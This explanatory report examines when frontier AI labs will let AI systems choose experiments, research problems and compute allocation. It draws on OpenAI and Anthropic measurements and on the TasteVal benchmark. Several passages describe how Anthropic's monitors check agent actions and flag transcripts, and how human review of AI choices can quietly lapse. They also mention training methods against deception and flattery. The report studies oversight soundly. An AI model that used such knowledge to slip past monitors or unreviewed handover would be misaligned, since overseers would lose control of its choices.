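# When AI labs will hand research direction to AI systems

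## The decisions that make up research direction

Research direction at an AI lab is the set of choices about what to work on, which experiments to run, which to continue or stop, and how to divide computing power among them. At the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AI systems now do much of the programming and look after many of the experiments, but people still make most of the choices about research direction. The date when AI takes over these choices will affect how fast AI improves and how much control people keep over it, and may well differ between kinds of choice.

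A lab trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model does well on large amounts of text or on tasks that a grader can score. Training runs on GPUs, specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and a large run can occupy thousands of them for months. Full-size runs are expensive, so researchers try ideas on small models first. In a typical experiment, they train one small model with a change and another without it, then compare the two. A change that helps gets a larger test, and one that keeps helping may go into the next big run.

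Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's podcast *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that the company uses more computing power (compute) for exploration, or trying out ideas, than for training the finished model. Whoever picks the experiments therefore controls a very large amount of compute.

### The research cycle

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the tasks involved in detail. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, and economists use it to estimate how much of each job machines could take over. Its closest entry to an AI researcher is too broad to be useful. The first task in that entry, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

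Epoch's list has over sixty tasks in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Suppose a team suspects that its model would get better at mathematics if it were trained on easier problems first. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth the time and chips (Decide). The team then plans a test (Design), writes the code and assembles the data (Build), and trains the models while keeping the hardware running (Run). Afterward, it works out whether the difference is real and what caused it (Analyze), and tells colleagues (Communicate). Their reactions inform the next decisions about what to research.

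Epoch split a task in two wherever the parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely where they require research taste, because people disagree about such tasks. Research taste is skill at picking problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. One task that requires it is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

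| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with a lookup, some brainstorming or polish | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
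| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects course, approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the opinions of three authors, who call them quite subjective, and Epoch AI published them in a newsletter that presents its writers' views rather than the institute's. The authors also concede that future AI might make progress in ways very unlike human research, in which case a list based on human workflows would not capture how that progress happens. The list still shows where deciding fits among the other things researchers do.

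### Three kinds of choice

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the work of the company's own AI agents by Epoch's categories, describes Decide as "what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate". Each part covers choices of very different size. "What to work on" can mean next week's test or a speculative project that takes years. "What to continue" can mean letting a run finish overnight or continuing a line of research after a bad quarter. "Where to allocate" can mean dividing a few chips within a team or setting each team's share. It is more useful to sort the choices by how serious a mistake would be and how soon anyone would notice it.

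Mistakes do the least damage in experiment selection, which is choosing the next experiment within a problem that is already set. Small experiments often give an answer within days, and a bad pick wastes some chip time and part of a researcher's week. But a team sees results only from the experiments it ran, so it can get decent results without realizing that it passed over better candidates.

Researchers and their team leads have usually made these choices. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they disagreed about how formulaic this detailed planning is, and so about how easily AI could take it over. People already delegate some of it, for instance when a junior researcher carries out an adviser's idea.

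Problem selection means choosing which research problems are worth working on, and it takes much longer to learn whether the choice was right. Chen's example is OpenAI's decision, more than two years before the interview, to work on reasoning, meaning language models that think through a problem before they answer. The existing training methods were working well, and he says the decision was very unpopular. By late 2025 he thought nobody would dispute it. This is only one example, and a research chief is more likely to tell an interviewer about a decision that worked out than about one that didn't.

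Owen's interviewees considered this high-level planning among the hardest parts of research to automate. They said it takes up little of their time, but a project's productivity depends on it. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They gave these opinions two years ago, before today's agents existed, so their distinction between detailed and high-level planning is more useful now than their forecasts.

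Compute allocation is the division of a lab's limited computing power among teams, projects and runs. To allocate compute at OpenAI, Chen said, he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, try to understand each one as deeply as they can, and rank them. The research organisation had about 500 people at the time. If they spent a full forty-hour week on this, they would have about eight minutes for each project.

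Chen also regards compute as one way leaders communicate priorities, so the ranking shows staff what matters. He described people responding by trying to make "backroom deals" for GPUs. In his account, the hardest decisions are refusals.

A public promise of compute doesn't guarantee that a team will receive it. OpenAI once pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never got that share and received far less, through a regular compute budget that the company reassesses every quarter. Nobody can now say what the team would have found with the full amount. Allocation decisions are generally hard to judge because a project that is denied compute produces no results that could show the denial was a mistake.

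Research as a whole also competes with products for compute. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. In June 2026, he said that the world's supply of compute will fall short of demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. If he is right, someone or something will have to ration compute for as long as the labs exist in their present form.

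Some compute is rationed without anyone ranking all the projects. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop. According to the company's anecdotal account, researchers had found other uses for the chips. So leaders set the large shares and the rules, but much of the actual allocation depends on what many individual people choose to run.

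OpenAI said in September 2026 that people set its priorities, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November the company still described humans as "central to AI development". These are the company's statements about itself, and they leave open how much judgment people exercise, since a person who picks from forty options and a person who glances at an AI's shortlist can both claim to have judged which ideas to pursue.

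### Degrees of delegation

Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-days a month. A GPU-day is one chip running for one day, so this is about 33 chips in constant use. The team has forty candidate experiments that would take 100 GPU-days each on average, so it can run about ten of them in a month. An AI system can have any of four levels of involvement in choosing which ten to run.

At the lowest degree, the AI advises. It might estimate the cost and likely result of all forty candidates and rank them. A researcher reads the candidates, treats the ranking as one opinion among several, and writes the month's list, without which nothing runs.

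When the AI proposes and a person approves, the AI writes the list of experiments, puts them in order, sets a budget for each and gives its reasons. The researcher reads the list, perhaps swaps two experiments for others, and signs. There is still a human in the loop, because the process cannot go on without a person's decision. But the researcher now judges ten experiments instead of forty, and nobody considers the thirty that the AI left out unless the researcher goes looking for them.

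Once the AI decides which experiments to run and a person keeps a veto, the default reverses, and the experiments the AI starts continue unless someone stops them. If an experiment uses 20 GPUs for five days, a researcher who cancels it after two days saves 60 of its 100 GPU-days, while one who first checks after five days saves none. The researcher's job becomes watching a queue for anything that seems wrong, which takes less time than choosing experiments but is much easier to skip in a busy week.

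Finally, the AI may decide without review. The researcher gives it a goal and the 1,000 GPU-days. The AI picks the experiments, stops the unpromising ones and moves their chips elsewhere, and the researcher reads the results at the end of the month. If they are poor, the researcher can change the goal or ask to return to the old arrangement, but the compute has already been used.

For the purposes of control, handover happens when an AI's choice takes effect without a person having judged it on its merits. This is always the case when the AI decides without review. When people can veto the AI's choices, it depends on whether anyone reviews them in time. A researcher who signs the AI's list without reading it has also handed over the decision, whatever the lab's procedures require, and an organisation chart would not show this.

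A lab can also hand over different choices to different degrees. AI might pick every team's experiments without review while two executives still rank 300 projects by hand. People would then decide how many resources each project gets, and AI would decide how to use them. But the AI's choices would also influence the rankings, because executives rank projects largely by their results, which depend on which experiments were run.

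### Being able and being allowed

Whether an AI can direct research and whether a lab lets it are separate questions, and either could come first. The team in the example could test the AI's ability fairly directly by giving half its budget to the AI's picks and half to the researchers' own for six months, then comparing what each half produced. If the AI's half does better, the team has learned something about the AI, but someone with authority still has to change who signs the list. That person may refuse despite the result because they answer for the budget, don't understand the AI's picks, or like choosing.

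Labs could also let AI systems make these decisions before the systems can make them well, and without ever formally deciding to trust them. Two executives with a few minutes for each of 300 projects have an obvious use for an AI that does the first pass, and they might adopt one before anyone has shown that it ranks projects well. A team that is short of time may start approving the AI's lists without reading them.

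Much of the available evidence mixes what AI can do with what people allow it to do. On Epoch's scale, a task reaches 5 only if AI can do it and people let the AI work without intervening. A Decide task could be rated 4 because the AI still needs correction, or because managers insist on approving its output even though it needs no correction. OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision", is likewise partly a target for what the system can do and partly a plan for what the company will permit.

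Tests of AI systems can help show whether an AI is able to direct research, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a lab will let it. That decision belongs to researchers and managers, who will weigh the AI's judgement against their own in a field where they are the experts. Psychologists have studied how people in other fields make this kind of choice for decades. Some people rely on an algorithm less than on themselves or another person, even when it is at least as good (algorithm aversion). Others give advice extra weight because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation), or accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Which of these tendencies prevails among AI researchers will affect whether a lab hands over research direction before an AI is good enough and, if it doesn't, how long it waits afterwards.

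People's general attitude to machine judgement will probably matter most where results come slowly. An AI that picks ten experiments a month has 120 outcomes after a year, enough for a sceptical team lead to form a view. An AI that picks research problems might have one or two outcomes in the same time, or none, so the people deciding whether to trust it would have little else to go on.

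## What the labs have delegated by late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of the share of their research that their own AI systems do. Agents, which are AI models that work through many steps by running code and reading the results, now do a large and fast-growing part of that research. People still make most of the choices about what research to do. In a few projects, though, agents have chosen the experiments after people picked the problem and decided how to score the answers.

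The companies measured their own work, in some cases using their own models as graders. Each company also has reasons to make its AI look capable and its staff look in charge. The figures are still the closest thing to direct public evidence on who directs research at these labs, although most measure how much work agents do rather than how much they decide.

### Hours and experiments at OpenAI

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in the company's November report. The August figure is about 25 hours, roughly the running time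 of one agent per person working day and night. But researchers run several agents at once, and more than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four.

Spending also rose. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Udinmwen put the daily figure for the heaviest users at up to $23,000. Running time and spending only measure activity, so an agent that works all night on a hopeless approach adds as many hours as one that finds something.

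The number of experiments per person is more relevant to research direction, since a person or an AI system has to choose each experiment. Among people who run experiments at OpenAI, that number was higher in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not be the main cause. Whatever the cause, a researcher who runs more experiments either spends more of the week choosing them or gives each choice less thought, and both make an agent's suggestions more tempting.

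### Why a small share of planning proves little

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work, measuring it in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the total. This fits the company's statement that people set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

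It is weak evidence for that statement, though, because stating a decision takes fewer tokens than writing code, and a token count doesn't measure how much either one affects the research. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code for an experiment and then 50 tokens advising the researcher to drop the idea because the gain was noise. The advice is about 0.1% of the agent's output, but it may determine what the team does for the next month. Another agent might write a ten-page plan that nobody follows.

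Planning can also remain a small share of AI output while the amount of planning grows greatly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If planning had kept a constant share of that output, the amount of AI-generated planning text would also have grown more than 50-fold.

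Academic scientists provide some evidence of how AI can influence research direction while taking up little of their time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When scientists were exploring directions, however, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

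So the AI contributed most to the choice of topic at the earliest and vaguest stage, when people can easily adopt a suggestion and forget where it came from. It only advised, which is the lowest degree of delegation. Academics may also work differently from staff at a frontier lab, and all three authors work for OpenAI or under contract to it. But if lab researchers ask AI for research directions in the same way, OpenAI's token chart would barely show it.

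### How often agents succeed

In its September report, OpenAI also estimated how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them from January to July, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose, but in the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might correct a file path or replace the whole approach, and only replacing the approach would count as directing the research.

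The November figures are for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reported that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, Udinmwen reported, failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

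These rates depend on which tasks people delegate as well as on how good the agents are. Suppose researchers give agents 50 checks on training runs and 50 inference coding tasks. At the success rates just given, the agents would complete about 52 of the 100. The researchers notice that the checks go better, so the next month they delegate 80 checks and 20 coding tasks. The agents now complete about 68, which raises the overall success rate by 16 percentage points even though the agents haven't improved.

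The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved, because people who come to trust agents may give them harder work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of the problem, but two tasks that each take three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty.

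For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This method is reasonable for a task such as repairing a script, because the script either runs afterwards or doesn't. But it would exclude most advice about which problem a team should work on for the next six months, because nobody knows the outcome when the session ends.

A perfect score on these tasks wouldn't mean that an agent directs research either, since a person chose each task. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could become very good at these tasks while still choosing only the method it uses.

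### What OpenAI's researchers say

In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or large volumes of poor-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

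If the researchers are right about who contributed what, agents went from carrying out ideas to helping produce important ones between one model and the next. Their account is better evidence about research direction than the number of hours agents run, but it relies on memory, and credit is hard to divide when an idea comes out of a long exchange between a researcher and an agent. OpenAI says people still decide which ideas deserve a large training run.

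The company also asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, so the exact number means little. But a ten-person team that made this trade would have six people left to judge the agents' output, and they would probably have to review less of it or review it faster. Researchers who value agents this highly may therefore end up delegating some judgement even if they only meant to delegate labour.

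### How much Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different approach in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where compute goes. To measure the first, the company built an index on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

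According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and arranged them in a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people at the company do each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

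In August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, decided how to fix it, made and tested the repair, and got an engineer's approval to deploy it.

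The 26% is an average over all kinds of research and engineering, so it shows almost nothing about research direction specifically. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, and high-level planning takes little of that time, according to Owen's interviewees. If choosing research problems took 3% of staff time, for instance, the index would be only three points higher at a company where Claude leads all of that work than at one where it leads none.

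Another problem is that Claude rated its own contribution. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for people who saw it.

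In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR couldn't determine whether they had, even with its level of access, so a single percentage won't be enough for the public to tell.

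Anthropic's oversight figures give more detail about small decisions. In August its agents made over a billion decisions, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection. IT之家 reported that about 50 of these go to a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they probably wouldn't flag an agent that wasted a day on a dull experiment.

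Nobody judges most of those billion decisions on their merits, so Anthropic must already have handed over a vast number of small choices, such as which file to read next or which setting to try. Few people would call these research direction, though a sequence of them can determine whether an idea gets a fair test. The company's third measurement shows how it divided compute between AI development and safety research during one week in July, but not who or what decided the split.

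### What Anthropic's staff keep for themselves

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They delegated tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation.

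The percentages are out of date because the models of the time were much weaker than today's, but respondents' reasons for delegating some tasks and not others may still hold. A choice of research problem is hard to check, mistakes in it have serious consequences, and many researchers presumably enjoy making it. One respondent was less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was. If these reasons still hold, staff would hand over problem selection last, and their enjoyment of it would be a reason to keep it even if an AI chose well.

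Staff also described what they delegated as a "moving target". Over the six months before the study, designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10% of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, even when it suggested a different way. This engineer no longer checked the alternatives and trusted that the software had done so. Planning code is a narrower job than planning research, but a researcher could easily come to trust an AI's list of experiments in the same way.

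By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, had risen 50 percentage points in six months to 76%. These figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also acknowledges that "large performance gaps persist" in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

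With so much new code, human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Delegating the coding led Anthropic to delegate part of the checking. A lab whose agents propose more experiments than its researchers can read would have a similar reason to let an AI screen them.

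Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses what to do next in a research session, a choice researchers make many times a day. It found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time.

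Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% result doesn't show that Claude generally chooses better than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more meaningful, since every model faced the same moments. The researchers in these sessions had made the choices themselves, so the result indicates what Claude might be able to do rather than what it had been allowed to do.

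### Agents that chose their own experiments

The simplest case is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. People choose the starting code, the goal and the checks, and Claude makes every other decision as it rewrites the code, times it and picks what to try next. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

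Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a public project called autoresearch along the same lines in 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. At that rate, it could run nearly a hundred experiments in an eight-hour night. Karpathy fixed the data, the length of each run, the scoring method and the one file that the agent may edit, and a person writes the agent's general instructions.

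Within those limits, the agent chooses experiments without review. There is little reason to review them, because a bad one wastes only five minutes on one chip and shows up immediately in the score. In the earlier example of a team with 1,000 GPU-days a month, each experiment took 100 GPU-days, so a team lead who let an agent choose those without review would be taking a much larger risk.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its agents the more open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The work was part of a project by Wen and colleagues on automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several Claude agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses, sharing their findings and using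 them to decide what to try next.

Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80%, for example, the humans' method would reach 64.6% and the agents' would reach 79.4%.

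The result shows that agents can go through many rounds of choosing and testing without someone to steer them, but not that an agent chooses experiments better than a person hour for hour. The agents had 800 hours in total, while two people working ordinary weeks would have had about 80. They also used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 for each hour an agent worked, and that total cost may matter more to a lab than the number of hours.

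People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic described setting the direction as the only meaningful human role. The agents scored very well, but the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to the company's full-size models. The score was an imperfect guide to what Anthropic would want from the method in practice. Somebody still had to notice that and decide whether the research deserved more compute.

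## How well AI systems choose experiments

A lab deciding whether to defer to an AI needs to know how much the AI achieves with the same chips and programmer that an expert would have. The comparison between Anthropic's agents and two researchers was less even than that.

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best model chose experiments better than the best of a group of experts, at least for small problems with a clear score. There is less evidence on choosing which problems to work on, and it is less favourable to AI. There is almost no evidence on dividing compute among projects.

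### Separating choice from coding

Many tests of AI research score only the finished product, so a model with mediocre ideas and clean code can beat one with good ideas and a bug. TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task, describes each experiment in words and interprets the results, but it can't write or run code. The Coder writes and runs the code, then reports the numbers without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. An automated monitor rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

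The test has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published a similar task that isn't in the test. In it, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text, and every language counts equally. The raw text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, with spam and website menus mixed in.

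A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, so it goes through all the Zulu text more than four times. The results show how the model did in each language. The Researcher then has to decide whether to filter out the spam, repeat the Zulu less often or try something else, and each attempt uses part of a fixed budget.

That budget is 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. Time spent thinking while the chip is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours. This is very little compute by a frontier lab's standards. A single experiment used 60 times as much in the earlier example of a team with 1,000 GPU-days a month.

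Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. The baseline is therefore harder to match than a typical attempt by one of these experts. Each of 20 AI models made six attempts per task.

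### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill at choosing experiments by how much compute it saves. Their compute multiplier is the compute the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

The expert and the model rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. In this example the expert's final score was lower, and the model passed it halfway through its budget. If the model's final score had been lower, and the expert had passed it after 10 hours while the model took all 40 to reach it, the model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

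Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, because a direct comparison with the experts can't measure how far a model exceeds the experts' best score.

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the result in half the time on the same chip, which is different from needing half as many chips. TasteVal measures only how well experiments are chosen one at a time, when each result can inform the next choice. Someone with a thousand chips has to choose many experiments at once.

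### Results against the experts

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score relative to the best expert | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
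| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. Its confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could be only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 include 1, so the test can't establish whether they beat the experts.

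Progress has been fast, though. The multiplier of the best available models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). GPT-5.2, released that December, needed several times as much compute as the experts. Opus 5.5's multiplier is slightly more than three doublings above GPT-5.2's. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in the multiplier of any one model, and forecasters can use it to estimate takeoff speed.

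Growth in final scores has not accelerated in this way. On a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert's result scores 1, final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Opus 5.5 scored only 14% higher than the experts.

The two measures can differ so much because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the rest. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours is only about 5% ahead at that point, but its multiplier is 2. Getting the same result in half the time is still very valuable to a lab that is short of chips. Final scores, which show a much smaller advantage, are the better guide if a lab hopes AI will find something its staff would never have found.

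An average run of Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip and all the agents. An expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much, at $9,123, mostly in salary. TasteVal's scores did not account for this difference.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found a similar advantage on problems that matter for safety. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The comparison is looser than TasteVal's because it sets the best methods from an automated search against what people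 developed in a working day. But the result makes it less likely that TasteVal's finding is peculiar to its eight tasks.

### What the experts did better

The best human experts were more careful about noise. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. If identical runs differ by 0.02, a change that appears to improve the score by 0.01 may have done nothing. The best experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

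Experts also proposed about twice as many experiments as recent models did and typically changed one thing in each. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled it unless the code had a bug. This wastes a few hours on a single chip, but it would matter more in a lab, where a false gain from a small experiment can lead to a test that costs a hundred times as much.

Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None counted as an invention, which required at least one important component that didn't exist in the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72% of their submissions also combined known techniques. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention,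 so this result gives little reason to prefer people. But it does mean that nobody has shown AI doing the kind of work that opens a new line of research.

The models' performance also depended on having a clear target. In the normal test, the Researcher gets a score on practice data that closely matches the hidden final test. Researchers at a lab often have to invent their own measure of progress and may choose a bad one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which they withheld the scoring rule and the practice scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

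With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower figures also compare a model without the scoring rule to experts who had it. The experts never attempted these versions, and their performance might have fallen too. The models responded sensibly by building their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often searched for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test contained. Still, a lab that hands over experiment selection should expect the AI's advantage to shrink when the team can't say exactly what they want to improve.

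Another limitation is that the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This keeps the comparison clean, but few researchers at a frontier lab now work that way. For a team lead considering whether to let an AI decide, the alternative is a researcher who listens to the AI and sometimes overrules it. TasteVal can't show whether that researcher would choose better or worse than the AI alone.

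### Predicting results before running experiments

Models are still far from being able to predict the result of every experiment, which would make running experiments almost unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments. They divided each error by the amount that scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. For example, if scores had typically changed by 0.02 and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5.

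Guessing that nothing would change gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation in training and scoring prevents the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between these two values, and on the current trend they would close 90% of the gap between them in October 2030. So prediction is improving slowly even though the compute multiplier doubles every few months. Models may be getting better at reacting to results rather than at foreseeing them, which would help them least when each experiment takes weeks.

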